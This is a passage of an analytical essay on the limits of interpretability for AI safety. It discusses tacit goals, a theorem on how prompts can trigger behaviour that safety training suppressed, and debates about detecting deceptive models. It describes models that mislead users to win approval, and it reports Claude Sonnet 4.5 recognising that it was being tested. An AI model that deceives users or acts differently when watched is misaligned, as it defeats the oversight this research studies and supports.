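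Cammarata argues that researchers blamed superposition for problems with other causes. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. Improving the architecture, while keeping the model size and training data the same, raised the share to 99–100%. Interpretable neurons would make a model easier to inspect, but they would not eliminate interference. For example, the connection from "IN" to "utions" involves only tokens, which need no interpretation, and it arises because 4,096 tokens share a running total of 256 numbers.

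### Goals that no part represents

A list of features can also miss a rule or goal that no feature represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations, such as a formula in a spreadsheet cell, from tacit ones. A system with a tacit representation behaves as if it knew a rule, but the rule is not written down anywhere inside it.

Some knowledge has to be tacit. Suppose a chess player looked up the rule for moving a knight before every knight move. The player would also have to know how to apply that rule, and if this required looking up another rule, the process would never end. Goals can be tacit too. Many animals are good at leaving descendants because they have many separate behaviours that together produce this result, even if nothing in the animal represents it as a goal.

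For example, a chess program might have three parts, which generate legal moves, look several moves ahead and count the pieces left on the board. It will sometimes attack two pieces at once with a knight, a tactic called a fork, although no part of it represents forks. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero also has a neural network that evaluates positions, and researchers can read some of its chess knowledge from that network. But when AlphaZero prefers a move because of a long search through later positions, it records the choice but may contain no explicit statement of why the move is better, because the reasons are spread across the search.

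Deception could arise in a similar way. A model might compare several replies and choose the one it predicts the user would approve of most. If users often approved of false answers, the model would mislead them without any feature for deception. Disabling the comparison could stop this, so the behaviour does depend on mechanisms. But comparing replies is useful, and an inspector would have no reason to list it as a harmful mechanism.

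This argument shows only that such cases are possible. A literal tree search inside a language model's weights would be surprising, although a model can compare options in its written reasoning. There is good evidence that language models explicitly represent many important things, including deception and the decision to refuse a request, and researchers can use those representations to look for specific dangers. But a guarantee based on a list of features requires the much stronger assumption that every danger has its own feature on the list.

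### Low probability is not zero

Safety training often makes a behaviour unlikely instead of impossible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that, under certain assumptions, this offers little protection against someone who can choose the prompt. They describe a model's text as a mixture of two sources:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

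P₋ is a badly behaved source, P₊ is a better-behaved one, and α is the share of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem has two main assumptions:

- Whatever the prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most γ, where γ is negative.
- However many sentences P₋ has already written, its next sentence still differs from what P₊ would write by more than β on average, measured as a KL divergence.

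Then for any ε > 0, there is a prompt that lowers the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The number of sentences it needs is

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The prompt is evidence about which source produced the text. On average, each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of P₋ by at least e^β. If α is one in a billion and β is 5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148, and just over four sentences make the two sources equally likely. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences. Making the bad source a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences. The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly zero.

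Other common precautions make the required prompt longer but don't rule it out. Generating n answers and showing only the best adds (log n)/β to the formula. With β = 5, choosing from 1,000 answers adds 1.4 sentences to the prompt. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to write more.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. When they gave the original model longer prompts written by this copy, the original behaved more like the copy. They estimated from the first few sentences that the change would take about three sentences, close to what they observed. Their estimate of β was about five times higher for the chat model than for the pretrained one. They conjecture that safety training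 may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

The theorem's assumptions are open to doubt. Any model's output can count as a mixture, for instance of different kinds of training text, so writing P as a mixture assumes little. Requiring P₋ to behave badly after every possible prompt is a much stronger assumption. Someone who writes abusive posts might still answer a question about gardening politely. Wolf and colleagues present their assumptions as one choice that makes the problem tractable and leave more realistic ones to future work. They also score single sentences, so the theorem does not directly cover a long answer whose harm depends on many sentences together.

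Their abstract says that, within the framework, a prompt can trigger any behaviour that has "a finite probability" of occurring. This claim depends on the framework's assumptions. For example, a program that picks every word at random has a tiny chance of writing any given harmful sentence, but no prompt can raise that chance. Language models also give almost every sentence a probability slightly above zero, so a model that had lost a harmful mechanism might still produce a harmful sentence by accident, even if it has no persistent source of bad behaviour for a prompt to bring out.

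The theorem therefore gives a reason to prefer removing harmful mechanisms over suppressing them, but it does not prove that every safety-trained model is easy to jailbreak. It also assumes a model without outside safeguards. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could help in theory, and they recommend research on methods that control a model's activations while it runs.

### Abilities that arrive later

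A prompt can give a model an ability it lacked. The models trained without text about biological weapons could still use dangerous information from an abstract supplied in the prompt. In this respect a language model is like a web browser, which runs programs contained in the pages it opens. Inspecting every line of the browser's own code and finding nothing harmful would not show that every page is safe.

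Tools extend a model's abilities further. A language model that plays chess badly can play very well if it has access to a chess program. Someone inspecting its weights would find the mechanism for calling the program but not the chess skill. The same applies to a model that can search the web, run code or call another model. A safety assessment of such a system has to cover what the tools can do and what permissions the model has.

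Further training can change the mechanisms on the list. In the comments on the post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), one reader worried that any interpretation of a model would quickly become outdated if the model kept learning while in use. A reply suggested that small updates would probably not break interpretability tools unless someone trained the model specifically to defeat them. If a model did keep learning on a large scale, its developer would already be spending heavily on training and could afford to update the tools regularly.

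That may keep a dictionary of features usable, but the safety conclusions could still become outdated. For example, an old dictionary might still describe a model's features accurately even after harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

### Finding a danger and ruling one out

One example proves that a model has a dangerous mechanism, but guaranteeing that it has none requires knowing that the search missed nothing. Ignoring this difference makes predictions about what interpretability can deliver seem more contradictory than they are.

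In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described the goal as a brain scan for AI with a high chance of finding a wide range of problems, including deception, power seeking and weaknesses to jailbreaks. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. As evidence of progress, he described an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

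Nanda no longer thinks interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. It might be harder for a deceptive AI to fake its internal processes than its answers, but interpretability has serious problems, including superposition and errors in its best tools. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and doubts that current kinds of research can achieve this for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and acknowledges that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs or inspect every latent in detail.

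Nanda originally wrote the post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception, but later added a note acknowledging that Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. The two positions are largely compatible, because a scan could find most problems and still be a poor basis for a guarantee. Suppose a model has 20 harmful mechanisms and a scan has an independent 90% chance of finding each one. It will find 18 on average, but has only a 12% chance of finding all 20. Even with a 99% chance of finding each one, it has an 18% chance of missing at least one.

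Amodei also hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks". That is a much stronger claim, because it covers every prompt. It is hard to see how a list of mechanisms could support it, since mechanisms could combine harmfully and a model could have tacit goals.

Several imperfect methods together can still make a failure much less likely. If interpretability misses 20% of problems and behavioural testing misses 10%, both will miss only 2%, provided that their failures are independent. But interpretability catches nothing extra if it misses everything that testing misses. This is why Nanda values interpretability as a source of evidence that may fail in different cases from other methods.

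The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives an example of such evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to have a misalignment rate of 0%, but it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic investigated this with steering, which changes a model's activations along a chosen direction. This simple technique worked better than more complicated methods. Finding this flaw in the test did not require a complete list of Sonnet's mechanisms.

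In a 2025 post, Nanda expected reading models' written reasoning to be an easier way to catch problems than interpretability. That method has since become less dependable. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and says such changes make it more urgent to monitor models' activations directly. Simple probes may help with this, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours in an interview that they are a "really boring technique" that works. But in the comments on the 2025 post, Nanda said it would be shocking if probes could detect deception with more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations with new generations of models.

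One commenter proposed a way to avoid proving that nothing was missed. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a new one from only those parts, leaving out any deceptive circuit hidden in the other 0.1%. Another commenter replied that existing explanations account for at most 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they try to explain. A reconstruction could also preserve something harmful in the exact strengths of its latents, even if every latent had a sensible label. If researchers solved both problems, the new model would have no unlisted mechanisms, but it could still combine the listed ones in harmful ways.
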